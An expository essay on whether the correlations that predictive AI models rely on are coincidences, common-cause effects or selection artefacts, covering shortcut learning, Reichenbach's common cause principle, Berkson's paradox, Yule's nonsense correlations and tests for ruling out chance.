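# Whether the correlations behind AI predictions are coincidences or have common causes

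## What makes two things go together, and what spurious means

Predictive AI systems estimate something unknown from other things that go together with it. A bank's model uses income and past loans to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and an image classifier uses patterns of pixels to estimate which animal is in a photograph. A feature is anything about an input that such a model can use, such as a named column in a table or a pattern in an image or text. Two things correlate when knowing one changes the odds of the other, and the relationship can be curved or straight.

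Many features predict an outcome without causing it, because prediction needs only correlation. Some of these correlations are accidents of the data at hand. Others last because a third factor keeps producing both the feature and the outcome. The two kinds can look exactly alike in the data, which makes it hard to decide whether to rely on the next prediction.

### How a model picks up correlations

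To train a model, a developer collects examples with the answers attached, such as photographs of animals labelled with the animal's name. A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers in many small steps to lower the average error over those examples, an approach called empirical risk minimisation. The examples usually carry no information about why a feature goes with an answer. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, that the trained model will favour a feature that is easy to learn and strongly tied to the answer, even if the tie is absent from later data.

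Usually many rules fit the same examples. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, showed this with a tiny dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules sort these images correctly: by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. A simple neural network learned position. Developers normally check a model with a held-out test, in which they keep a random part of the data out of training and measure the model's accuracy on it. The held-out images here had the same layout as the training images, so the network did very well, and a network that had learned shape would have done just as well. The network dropped to guessing only when the researchers moved the stars and moons around. Position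 was a shortcut, a feature that predicts well in the training data but that the developer didn't mean the model to use.

The same thing happens with real data. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a language model to spot fake news in Urdu on a collection whose fake articles averaged 117 words and whose real ones averaged 35. On held-out articles from that collection the model scored 0.93 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. On a second collection, where both kinds averaged roughly 160 to 170 words, it labelled 13,350 of 13,388 articles fake, although half were real. Haroon's explanation is length: by the standard of the first collection, nearly everything in the second was long. (Haroon gives the second result as an F1 of 0.005 averaged over both classes. A model that calls nearly everything fake in a balanced set would get about a third on that average, so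 0.005 is probably the score on the real articles alone.)

More data of the same kind does not solve the problem of spurious correlations, since large datasets have their own regularities. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) attributes part of large language models' high performance to a learned link between sentence structure and subject area. This explanation is tentative for GPT-4o and Llama 4 because the researchers could not confirm what data those models were trained on.

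### Five sources of a correlation

Accuracy, then, leaves open where a correlation comes from. There are five possibilities, and in practice they mix.

Two things may go together by chance. In all seventeen US presidential elections from 1936 to 2000, the party in the White House won if Washington's American football team had won its last home game before the election, and lost if the team had lost. If each match were a coin toss, the odds against such a run would be about 131,000 to one, but the run is less surprising given how many sports results, prices and weather records somebody could have compared with elections. The streak broke in 2004. Such a correlation is coincidental. No lasting process produces it, so there is no reason to expect it in new data.

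The feature may cause the outcome, as a long drought causes a poor harvest.

The outcome may also cause the feature. Lice are sensitive to body temperature and leave a host who runs a fever. Europeans in the Middle Ages noticed that sick people rarely had lice, and concluded that lice were good for the health. The absence of lice was a good sign of illness, but putting lice on a patient would not have cured them. With written text, it can be hard to tell which way the causation runs. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, points out that a reviewer may choose words to fit a verdict already in mind, so that the verdict causes the text, or an annotator may read the text and reach a verdict from it.

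A common cause of two things is a third factor that influences both. The standard example is the barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) uses as its first illustration. The mercury often falls shortly before a storm, but the barometer doesn't influence the weather. A drop in atmospheric pressure causes both the falling mercury and the storm. If the pressure drops but the mercury in a faulty barometer doesn't move, the storm is just as likely as it would have been with a working one. Once we know the pressure, the barometer reading doesn't help us predict the storm. Philosophers say that the pressure screens off the reading from the storm, a condition that can be stated exactly in probability theory.

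The last possibility is a selection effect, a correlation that arises from the way cases entered the dataset. Suppose a college admits applicants who are outstanding either at sport or in exams. The athletes it admits will tend to have worse marks than its other students, even if the two talents are unrelated in the general population, because applicants who were poor at both were rejected.

Selection effects matter a great deal in machine learning, because somebody has to assemble the data. A widely used English collection of "fake and real news" takes its 21,417 real articles from a single news agency, Reuters, and its 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found the agency's name in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A model that saw only each article's topic label, without any of the text, sorted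 the held-out articles perfectly. Removing the labels, the agency's name and the duplicate articles only lowered F1 from 0.99 to 0.98, because the house style of Reuters runs through the whole text. Three models trained on this collection ranked true and false hardly better than chance when tested on a collection of short political statements, though this was a hard test, since the statements averaged 18 words and the articles about 415. But a model trained on the earlier articles lost almost no performance on the later ones, which shows that a selection effect can be quite stable as long as people keep collecting the data in the same way.

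### Two senses of "spurious"

The usual word for a correlation that one should not trust is "spurious", and it has two meanings that people often run together.

Statisticians have used the word "spurious" since the early days of their subject. Karl Pearson, who with Udny Yule developed the main interpretations of correlation that statisticians still use (Aldrich (1995), *Correlations Genuine and Spurious in Pearson and Yule*, gives the history), applied it to mixtures. Combining several groups that each lack a correlation can produce one, which Pearson wrote "may properly be called spurious" (UCLA's *Pearson’s Shock* reproduces the passage). For example, giraffes are taller than rhinos and see better, so height goes with eyesight in a mixed herd even if it does so in neither species. Statisticians now call a correlation spurious whenever neither thing causes the other, whether the reason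 is coincidence or a third factor. This includes the barometer and the storm, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives as its example of a spurious regularity.

In everyday use, a spurious correlation is a fluke. Woodhouse (2025), in *When two things seem linked (but aren’t)*, a guide for general readers, lists "spurious patterns (flukes)" and confounding, which is correlation through a third factor, as separate types of correlation. A statistician would call both spurious.

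This ambiguity can mislead people in an argument. *Correlation, Causation, and Confusion*, in The New Atlantis, recounts how Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, doubted that smoking caused lung cancer and pointed out that apple imports were correlated with the divorce rate. The comparison is an objection only to the claim that smoking causes cancer. If some inherited trait had caused both the smoking and the cancer, the correlation would have been spurious in the statistician's sense, but an insurer would still have been right to expect more lung cancer among smokers.

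| Source of the correlation | Example | Spurious to a statistician? | Expected in new data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Football results and elections | Yes | No |
| Feature causes outcome | Drought and a poor harvest | No | Yes, while the mechanism works as before |
| Outcome causes feature | Absence of lice and fever | No | Yes, while the mechanism works as before |
| Common cause | Barometer and storm | Yes | Yes, while the cause acts on both as before |
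| Selection effect | Sport and marks at the college | Yes | Only in data collected the same way |

The fourth row is where the two senses come apart. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, illustrate it with the moon. Its phase governs the tidal range, which is the difference between high and low water, and also how bright the night gets. Altering the tide would not change the light, and floodlights on the beach would not move the sea, so the correlation between tide and light is spurious by the statistical definition. It is also a lasting fact of nature, and Bell and Wang expect that a model which predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do reasonably well. (The relationship is a curve. Tides are largest around full moon and again around new moon, so the brightest and the darkest nights both go with big ones.)

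Machine-learning researchers mostly use "spurious" in a third sense, close to the everyday one but wider. Ye and colleagues begin with the statistical definition, but they object to spurious features because the link between these features and the answer tends to change when the data change. Eisenstein separates "non-causal" from "non-robust" but reports an argument that they amount to much the same thing: a complex system consists of many fairly independent parts, and a change of setting usually alters only a few of them, so correlations that do not rest on direct causation are more likely to break.

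Eisenstein's own example is about restaurant reviews. Half the reviews are about pizza and half are about sushi. A pizza review is favourable with probability (1 + α)/2 and a sushi review with probability (1 − α)/2, where α is a number between −1 and 1 that represents the tastes of the local reviewers. If α is 0.6, 80% of the reviews containing the word "pizza" are favourable. In a town where α is −0.6, only 20% are, so a model that had learned to treat the word as praise would be wrong about 80% of pizza reviews there. The word "amazing" is a more reliable sign of a good review, since it is hard to imagine a town where reviewers use it to complain.

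In both the pizza and moon examples, the feature is correlated with the outcome but doesn't cause it. Whether such a correlation lasts depends on how steady its source is. The pizza correlation can easily break because reviewers' tastes differ from town to town, while the moon correlation holds because the moon affects the tides and the night sky in the same way every year. So knowing that a correlation is spurious in the statistical sense helps very little in deciding whether to predict with it.

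### What researchers object to

Bell and Wang, a machine-learning researcher and a sociologist, wanted to know what their colleagues mean by "spurious" in practice. For a study in *Big Data & Society*, they searched the database Semantic Scholar for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut", and found 713 papers that had at least one citation and a free PDF. They drew 200 at random and discarded the irrelevant and poor ones, which left 49. They then added 16 papers that the bibliographies cited often. Both read these 65 papers closely and agreed on a set of categories, which they then applied to the 222 relevant papers among the remaining 513, for a total of 287.

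Only 12 of the 287, or 4%, used a causal definition. One that does, too recent for any such survey, is *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), on the memory of AI agents, which puts common causes first among its types of spurious correlation. The other papers left the term loose or relied on one or more of four grounds for objecting to a correlation, which Bell and Wang call pragmatic frames:

| Frame | What researchers expect of a model | Papers |
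|---|---|---|
| Generalizability | It uses correlations that hold in unseen data | 126 (44%) |
| Relevance | It uses correlations that are relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| Harmfulness | It avoids correlations that do social or ethical harm | 80 (28%) |
| Human-likeness | It uses correlations that a person would use | 53 (18%) |

A paper could fall under several frames. The percentages are rough, because readers judged how to classify each paper and the search found only work that uses one of three phrases, which would miss papers that discuss confounding in other words. Still, 4% is so low that misclassifying some papers would hardly change the overall result.

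Each frame depends on a decision that the data cannot settle. Relevance depends on how someone defines the task. Photographs of waterbirds usually have water in the background, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats the water as spurious because the model is supposed to look at the bird. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the paper adds, the water would be relevant and the bird's appearance spurious. Generalizability depends on which unseen data the model is supposed to handle. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, and Bell and Wang complain that researchers rarely specify the ones they care about. Human-likeness requires a settled account of how people see and reason, which psychology does not have, and it is an odd standard for models meant to outdo people at medical diagnosis.

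Some correlations are called spurious because using them causes harm, and this sense of the word has the least to do with coincidence. Minority groups are the target of much online abuse, so mentions of them correlate steadily with abusive language. A filter that uses this correlation will also block innocent posts by and about the same people. The correlation is not a coincidence, and Bell and Wang do not regard it as spurious in the statistical sense, but there are good reasons to keep a filter from acting on it.

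The same correlation can also be spurious under one frame and acceptable under another. A harbour master might reject moonlight as irrelevant to a model of tides, or accept it because it keeps predicting them. Someone could also fault a chest X-ray model under all four frames for recognising which hospital made the scan, and still not know why the hospital was correlated with the disease. Generalizability comes closest to what a user of predictions needs, but it is a claim about data that do not exist yet, and the example of the stars and moons showed that a held-out test cannot establish it. To claim today that a learned correlation will generalize, a developer needs some reason besides the test score to think it is not a coincidence.

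## The principle that correlations have common causes, and its exceptions

A general principle about causes might supply such a reason. The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach set it out in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. Hofer-Szabó, in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, quotes the short version: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." For example, when both lamps in a room go out at once, we look for a blown fuse, because two bulbs are unlikely to burn out in the same second. When two neighbouring geysers spout irregularly but always together, we suppose that one reservoir of hot water feeds both.

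### Reichenbach's four conditions

The exact version concerns probabilities, which Reichenbach understood as long-run frequencies, so it doesn't apply to a chance pattern in one batch of data, such as the match between the football results and the elections. Two kinds of event, X and Y, are positively correlated if P(X and Y), the probability that both happen, is greater than P(X) × P(Y), the probability that both would happen if they were independent. According to the principle, if X and Y are positively correlated, either one causes the other or some earlier event Z causes both. If Z causes both, it has to meet four conditions.

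Suppose it rains on half the days in a town. A teacher takes the bus to work on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, and cycles on the rest. The terrace of a café across town is empty on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Let Z be rain, X the teacher taking the bus, and Y the empty terrace.

| Condition | In the example |
|---|---|
| P(X and Y given Z) = P(X given Z) × P(Y given Z) | On rainy days, the terrace is no likelier to be empty when the teacher takes the bus |
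| P(X and Y given not Z) = P(X given not Z) × P(Y given not Z) | The same is true on dry days |
| P(X given Z) > P(X given not Z) | The teacher takes the bus more often when it rains |
| P(Y given Z) > P(Y given not Z) | The terrace is empty more often when it rains |

The two equations state screening off exactly. The inequalities express the idea, common to nearly all probabilistic theories of causation, that a cause makes its effect more likely. Spohn, in *On Reichenbach's Principle of the Common Cause*, explains why the principle includes the equations too. If the bus and the terrace were still correlated on rainy days, we would have to look for a further common cause to explain the remaining correlation. So according to the principle, there is what Spohn calls a total common cause, one that accounts for the whole correlation.

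Over 1,000 typical days, the figures look like this:

| | Bus and empty terrace | Bus only | Empty terrace only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 rainy days | 320 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| 500 dry days | 20 | 80 | 80 | 320 |
| All days | 340 | 160 | 160 | 340 |

The teacher takes the bus on 500 of the 1,000 days, and the terrace is empty on 500. If the two were independent, both would happen on 250 days, a probability of 0.25. Both happen on 340, a probability of 0.34. Somebody who sees the teacher get on the bus should raise their estimate of the chance of an empty terrace from 50% to 68% (340 out of 500). But somebody who can see the sky learns nothing more from the bus. On rainy days the terrace is empty 80% of the time whether the teacher takes the bus (320 of 400 days) or cycles (80 of 100), and on dry days it is empty 20% of the time either way.

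Hofer-Szabó derives a formula for the excess over independence:

P(X and Y) − P(X) × P(Y) = P(Z) × P(not Z) × [P(X given Z) − P(X given not Z)] × [P(Y given Z) − P(Y given not Z)]

Here that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09, the gap between 0.34 and 0.25. If any of the four factors drops to zero, the correlation disappears. In a month when it rains every day, P(not Z) is zero and we can't infer anything about the terrace from the bus. The correlation also disappears if the teacher sells the bicycle, even though rain still empties the terrace.

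Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proved in 1976 that when a common cause screens off two effects from each other, the effects can't be more strongly correlated with each other than either is with the cause. In the rain example, the excess is 0.09 for bus and terrace and 0.15 for rain and terrace. So a feature that predicts an outcome only through a common cause never predicts it better than the cause itself would.

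In practice we have to measure the common cause, and a poor measurement does not screen off its effects completely. Suppose our record of the rain is wrong on one day in ten, at random. Among the days recorded as rainy, the teacher takes the bus on 74% and the terrace is empty on 74%. If the two were independent, both would happen on about 55% of those days, but both happen on 58%. The record removes much of the correlation but not all of it, although rain is the only common cause. Rough categories have a similar effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if a common cause has many possible values, each exact value should screen off the effects, but a group of values generally won't. For example, if downpours emptied both the bicycle lanes and the terrace more thoroughly than drizzle, a record that only distinguished wet days from dry ones would leave some correlation.

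A common cause can also lie far in the past. The encyclopedia cites English words that begin with f and have Spanish counterparts in p, such as foot and *pie*, fish and *pez*, father and *padre*. Both languages inherited these words from Proto-Indo-European, and one old consonant became f in the Germanic branch and p in the Romance branch. Nobody has spoken Proto-Indo-European for thousands of years, but the correlation still helps learners guess old words. It fails for newer ones, such as football, which is *fútbol* in Spanish. So a cause that stopped acting long ago can support a prediction about a new case if it also acted on that case.

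### From three events to a whole network

Most datasets have more than three variables, and causes that act through other causes. The modern way to describe these relationships is a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each variable to those it influences directly, and no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. In the example, the rain has arrows to the bus and the terrace. We could add air pressure, with one arrow to the rain and another to a barometer.

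The causal Markov condition connects such a graph with probabilities. Once we fix the values of a variable's direct causes, the variable is independent of everything else in the graph except its own direct and indirect effects. If we know whether it is raining, then neither the bus nor the barometer nor the air pressure helps us to predict the terrace. If we know the pressure, the barometer is independent of the other three. An equivalent way to put the condition is that the probability of any complete state of affairs is a product with one term for each variable:

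P(pressure) × P(barometer given pressure) × P(rain given pressure) × P(bus given rain) × P(terrace given rain)

If each variable has two values, there are 32 possible combinations. An unrestricted description would require 31 separate probabilities, but the product requires only nine.

Reichenbach's principle follows from this condition. In a causal graph that satisfies it, two variables can be correlated only if some path between them has no two arrows meeting head to head. If neither variable causes the other, that path can't run in a single direction between them, so it must contain a variable with arrows leading out towards both. That variable is a common cause, and the full set of such common causes screens the two off from each other.

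The condition holds only if the graph includes every common cause of its variables, a requirement known as causal sufficiency. If we delete the rain and the pressure from the graph, the bus and the terrace are still correlated, but no arrow accounts for the correlation. Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that the condition holds when each variable depends on its direct causes plus a random disturbance of its own, and the disturbances are independent of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to treating this as a proof of Reichenbach's principle, because it comes close to assuming the principle. We expect the disturbances to be independent because they have no causal connection, and inferring "no correlation" from "no causal connection" relies on the principle.

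### Bread prices and sea levels

The best-known counterexample is the philosopher Elliott Sober's. He first published it in 1987 and defended it in *Venetian sea levels, british bread prices* (2001). Over the past two centuries, the sea has risen in Venice and bread has become dearer in Britain. San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reproduces the figures with which Sober illustrates the point:

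| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level in Venice | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
| Price of bread in Britain | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 |

The average sea level is 26.5 and the average price is 11.625. Each is above its average in half the years, so if they were independent, both would be above average in a quarter of the years. Instead, both are above average in the same half, years 5 to 8. Neither causes the other. They rise for separate reasons, and Sober sees no plausible common cause.

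Kevin Hoover, an economist, replied that this isn't a correlation in the sense the principle requires. When we estimate a probability by counting, we normally treat the cases as independent draws from an urn whose contents stay the same. Eight years of sea levels aren't draws of this kind, because each year's level is close to the previous year's and the average drifts upwards. Hoover therefore distinguishes an association, which is a property of the figures we have, from a correlation, which is a property of the probabilities behind them, and he finds only an association here.

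The philosopher Daniel Steel instead treated the figures as a mixture, like the herd of giraffes and rhinos, that combines an early period of low water and cheap bread with a later one of high water and expensive bread. According to San Pedro, Steel accepts that the correlation is genuine and contradicts the principle as Reichenbach stated it, but thinks the principle shouldn't be applied to data that drift over time.

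Both replies have problems. If we exclude everything that drifts or carries over from one day to the next, we also lose many of the cases that made the principle attractive. One of Reichenbach's examples concerns two actors who fall ill after sharing meals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an actor who is ill today is more likely than usual to be ill tomorrow. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, found problems both with the attempts to explain the counterexample away and with the claim that it has no practical consequences.

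Sober, Hoover and Steel agree that two trends can match closely without any common cause, and for somebody building a model this matters more than the dispute over the word "correlation". Udny Yule studied such cases in 1926. In Sober's figures, the usual correlation coefficient (1 for a perfect straight-line relationship, 0 for none) is 0.99 between sea level and bread prices. It is 0.47 between their yearly changes, and even that depends on a single interval, year 4 to year 5, because the sea rises by exactly 1 in every other interval. A model that predicted bread prices from the sea level would still pass a held-out test if the developer picked the held-out years at random from the same period, but it would go wrong as soon as one of the trends changed.

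This kind of data is common. Reiss says in *Suppes’ Probabilistic Theory of Causality and Causal Inference in Economics* that most economic variables are time series, and that data from a single date often mix populations, which causes the same difficulty.

### The patients in a hospital

Selection effects also seem to break the principle. Take a town of 10,000 people in which 1,000 have disease A and 1,000 have disease B. The diseases are independent, so 100 people have both. The hospital admits everybody with either disease, and for other reasons it admits 10% of the 8,100 people who have neither. Its records then contain 2,710 patients:

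| | With B | Without B | Share with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with A | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Patients without A | 900 | 810 | 53% |

In the town, 10% of people have B whether or not they have A, but in the hospital, A seems to protect people against B. The effect is usually called Berkson's paradox, after Joseph Berkson's 1946 paper on hospital data, though Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with finding it in 1918. The principle still applies even though the correlation is negative, because it is also a positive correlation between having A and not having B. We would therefore expect to find a common cause, but there isn't one.

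The causal Markov condition handles this case correctly. Arrows run from both diseases to admission. A path whose arrows meet head to head like this normally produces no correlation between its ends, but it does once we hold fixed the variable where they meet. Looking only at patients holds admission fixed, because all of them were admitted. The principle can therefore fail in the hospital's records even if it holds for the town.

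Glymour proves that, for events that either happen or don't, two independent causes that are each correlated with an effect can't also be independent once the effect is fixed. Reichenbach wrongly thought that a common effect would usually screen off its causes from each other, as a common cause does with its effects.

A model trained on the hospital's records would learn to treat the absence of A as a sign of B, and this would be correct for new patients admitted under the same rules. If the town used the model to screen everyone, the model would give people without A a 53% chance of having B, more than five times the true figure. A bank has a similar problem, because it learns who repays only from the people it chose to lend to. This is probably the most damaging exception in machine learning, because a held-out test can't reveal it.

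### Overlaps, hidden causes and quantum physics

Some correlations need no cause because they follow from what the words mean. Arntzenius (1993), in *The Common Cause Principle*, imagines a list of readings from two instruments in which one always shows 1 when the other shows 0. This looks mysterious until we learn that one instrument shows whether a particle is in the left half of a box and the other shows whether it is in the right half. If the two regions mostly overlapped, the correlation would be imperfect but no more mysterious. Such overlaps are common in tables of data. A household's spending on rent is part of its total spending, and the shares of a budget that go on rent and on everything else must add up to 100%. Such a correlation can be very reliable, but a developer would be wrong to explain it by a common cause, because it follows from how the quantities are defined.

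In other cases there is a common cause, but the available description of it doesn't screen off its effects. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process makes a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant exactly when it makes the chemical. Given that the process has started, the two appear together with probability 0.8, but if the start of the process screened them off, that probability would be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Glymour objected that no such factory exists. Perhaps a closer look at any real one would reveal a further event that settles both outcomes, but a dataset may record only that the process started.

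Arntzenius imagines Cleopatra giving a hundred slaves a goblet of wine each, with a single deadly molecule in every goblet, and ordering them to drink half. Those who swallow the molecule find both hands turning red before they die. Redness in one hand is therefore correlated with redness in the other, and the common cause is the position of the molecule in the goblet, which nobody can see. Arntzenius concludes that the principle can't hold within a class of events if some of their causes lie outside it. The variables in a dataset nearly always have some causes that the dataset doesn't include.

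The most famous exception comes from physics and has no bearing on records of loans or patients. Physicists can prepare pairs of particles and send them in opposite directions through two magnets, which deflect each particle up or down with equal chance. When the magnets are parallel, the two particles always go opposite ways. A common cause could explain this if each pair left its source with properties that determined the opposite results. John Bell showed that any such explanation limits how strongly the results can be correlated when the magnets stand at various angles. Quantum theory predicts correlations above this limit, and experimenters have observed them. Bell's argument also assumes that the setting of one magnet doesn't affect the result at the other, and that the hidden cause is independent of how the experimenters choose the settings. Nobody can test these assumptions without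 access to the hidden cause, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count the experiments as a strictly empirical refutation of the principle.

### Existence, identification and plausibility

Someone who says a correlation "has a common cause" may mean that some common cause exists, that they have identified it, or only that one is plausible. These claims need different evidence.

It is surprisingly easy to claim that a correlation has some common cause. Gábor Hofer-Szabó, Miklós Rédei and László Szabó proved that for any correlation between ordinary (non-quantum) events, one can enlarge the set of events under consideration to include a new one that meets all four of Reichenbach's conditions. The new event is a mathematical construction and need not correspond to anything in the world. For the bread and the sea, San Pedro uses the event "the year is in the second half of the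 period". Both quantities are certain to be above average in the second half and neither is in the first, so the correlation vanishes within each half. But San Pedro admits not knowing how a date could be a cause. Since one can always appeal to a hidden event of some kind, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that no observation could falsify the principle if a common cause need only meet the four conditions. For the same reason, a developer who insists that there must be some common cause has not told users when the correlation will fail.

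To identify a common cause, one has to name a candidate, measure it and see whether the correlation disappears once its value is fixed. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that some common causes fail the conditions and that some things that meet them are not common causes. For instance, the correlation between air pressure and the empty terrace disappears once we fix whether it rains, but this is because rain is a link in the chain between them. A candidate that fails may still be the common cause, as the faulty record of the rain showed. Telling these cases apart takes other evidence, about timing and about how the candidate acts on each effect, and statistical tests for hidden causes can supply only part of it.

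Even when we have identified a common cause, it may not have been at work on a particular occasion. Suppose Reichenbach's two actors eat tainted food on one night in ten, and each falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. The probability that both fall ill is 0.64 if the food was tainted and 0.01 if it wasn't, a ratio of 64 to 1. But untainted nights are nine times as common, so if both actors are ill tonight, the odds that the food was tainted are 64 to 9, or a probability of about 88%.

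Sober would assess common causes in general this way, by comparing how probable the observations would be with a common cause and without one. We often don't have these probabilities, so we must judge plausibility from what else we know. Sober rejects a common cause for the bread and the sea on these grounds, calling it "simply not very plausible, given the rest of what we believe". Such background knowledge is evidence, but it often fits several causes equally well. Someone who noticed that the terrace was empty when the teacher took the bus, but kept no record of the weather or the day of the week, might suppose that rain explained both. They might also suppose that the teacher cycles to work on weekdays and takes the bus to visit relatives at weekends, when the office workers who usually fill the terrace are at home. Both explanations are plausible and would produce the correlation. In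 a dry summer, though, the bus would keep predicting the empty terrace if the weekend explanation were true, but not if rain were the cause.

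## How a model comes to learn a coincidence

Correlations are often due to chance. If a developer compares enough features with an outcome, some will match it closely by luck, and a training procedure that rewards close matches will lead the model to use them.

### Searching many features

Suppose a hospital has scored how well 100 patients recovered from an operation. A researcher adds 10,000 columns of random numbers to the records and calculates each column's correlation with recovery. The true correlation is zero for every column, but with only 100 patients the measured correlations scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Unrelated quantities would produce a correlation of at least 0.26 in either direction only about 1% of the time, so a correlation that strong passes a significance test at the 0.01 level. About 100 of the random columns reach it. The strongest has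 a correlation of about 0.4, which would look like good evidence of a real relationship to somebody who had seen only that column.

Statisticians call this the problem of multiple comparisons. Even with only 20 independent tests at the 0.05 level and nothing to find, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

Combining features produces an even stronger coincidental correlation. If the researcher reverses the sign of the columns with a negative correlation and then adds up all 100 that passed, the total has a correlation of about 0.95 with recovery. In the next 100 patients it would have none. Training a neural network has much the same effect, even though it doesn't test columns one at a time, because it can settle on any of a huge number of patterns.

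More cases make chance correlations much weaker. With 10,000 patients instead of 100, the strongest of the 10,000 random columns would have a correlation of only about 0.04.

### Do large databases have to contain patterns?

Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, argue that any large enough database must contain regularities simply because of its size, whatever it records. They were replying to Chris Anderson, who argued in a 2008 Wired magazine essay that scientists with enough data could rely on correlations and do without theories.

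The argument starts from Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a structure has to be before some kind of order is unavoidable. For example, any party of six people includes either three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. This is because any guest, say Ann, either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three of them. If she knows three, then either two of them know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with Ann, or all three are strangers to one another. The same reasoning works, with acquaintances and strangers swapped, if she is a stranger to three.

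A similar theorem applies to strings of digits. The string 01100110 has no three equal digits that are equally spaced, but every string of nine binary digits contains three, and there are 512 such strings. For any number of equal digits, every long enough string contains that many equally spaced. We can write any database as a string of digits, so a large enough database contains such patterns even if somebody filled it by tossing coins.

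Calude and Longo call a correlation spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database, which is stricter than either of the usual senses. Almost all long strings are random, meaning that no computer program much shorter than the string can produce it. For instance, the chance that a random string of 2,048 bits can be compressed by 13.6% is below 1 in 10⁸². Calude and Longo conclude that most correlations in very large databases are spurious.

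The theorems are sound, and they show that finding some pattern in a large database is not in itself evidence of a process behind it. They imply much less about trained models, because they only guarantee a pattern somewhere among the entries, while a useful feature has to correlate with the outcome across cases in general, including new ones. We can't use the trio at the party to predict whether a seventh guest will know them. The theorems also require enormous databases. For example, a string of 10³⁰ binary digits can still lack 100 equally spaced digits that are all the same.

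The step to "most correlations" is weaker still, because it treats a real database as a random pick from all possible strings. Calude and Longo took the 13.6% figure from the average saving of good compression programs. If programs routinely save that much on real files but almost never would on random ones, real files are not typical random strings. Their stated aim is more modest, though, since they object only to letting the search for correlations replace scientific explanation.

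### Yule's nonsense correlations

Some coincidental correlations appear without a search through many variables. Yule (1926) plotted the Church of England's share of all marriages against the death rate for each year from 1866 to 1911. Both fell, and their correlation is 0.95, according to Statpics' *Nonsense! Correlations!* (2014). If the 46 years were independent observations of unrelated quantities, a correlation beyond 0.29 would turn up only one time in twenty. Yule imagined an enthusiast attributing both declines to the progress of science, but Yule himself thought the correlation was nonsense.

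The usual test fails here because it treats each year as independent of the others. In a random walk, for example, a value starts at zero and goes up or down by 1 at each step, depending on a coin toss. Once the value is high, it tends to stay high for a long time, so even hundreds of steps may amount to only a few long rises and falls. With so few, two separate walks can easily rise and fall together, or move in opposite directions, by chance.

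Chance correlations between two columns of 500 independent random numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.045, which shrinks as the columns grow. But *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021) explains that the correlation between two independent random walks stays spread over the whole range from −1 to 1, however long the walks run. Philip Ernst, Larry Shepp and Abraham Wyner calculated in 2017 that its standard deviation is nearly 0.5. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) describes the same problem in measures that also detect curved relationships.

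One remedy, which we applied to Sober's sea levels and bread prices, is to correlate the changes from one step to the next, because the steps of a random walk are independent even though its levels are not. The problem is also milder for series that keep returning to an average. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) reviews results showing that chance correlations between such series settle towards zero as the series get longer, though more slowly if the pull towards the average is weak.

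### Ruling out chance

The basic defence is the held-out test. In the hospital example, the researcher would use the first 100 patients to find promising columns and then check those columns on another 100 patients. About one of the 100 columns that passed would pass again, and the total's correlation would drop from 0.95 to about zero.

This works only if the held-out cases play no part in the search. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, describes a common error in which the developer selects features using the whole dataset and splits off the test cases afterwards. With 200 patients and 10,000 random columns, the strongest column across all the patients would have a correlation of about 0.28, and on average it would have about the same correlation in the held-out half, because those patients' data were used to select it. Lones also warns against splitting time series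 at random, since the model then trains on data from after the period it has to predict. The developer should hold out the most recent data instead.

A second defence is to correct for the number of comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 10,000 columns, a significance level of 0.01 becomes one in a million, and a column needs a correlation of about 0.47 to pass. The best random column, at about 0.4, fails, but a column with a true correlation of 0.3 would also fail about 97% of the time. The developer also has to count every test, including those that found nothing, and nobody knows that number for a neural network.

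A permutation test avoids the counting. The developer shuffles the outcomes, so that each patient's record has another patient's recovery score. This breaks any link between the features and the outcome but preserves the correlations among the features. The developer then repeats the whole procedure, including the search, and records the best result. Doing this 999 times gives 999 results produced by luck alone. If four of them are at least as good as the real one, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. In the hospital example, the strongest correlation would fall between about 0.35 and 0.44 in nine shuffles out of ten, so chance alone could easily produce 0.4.

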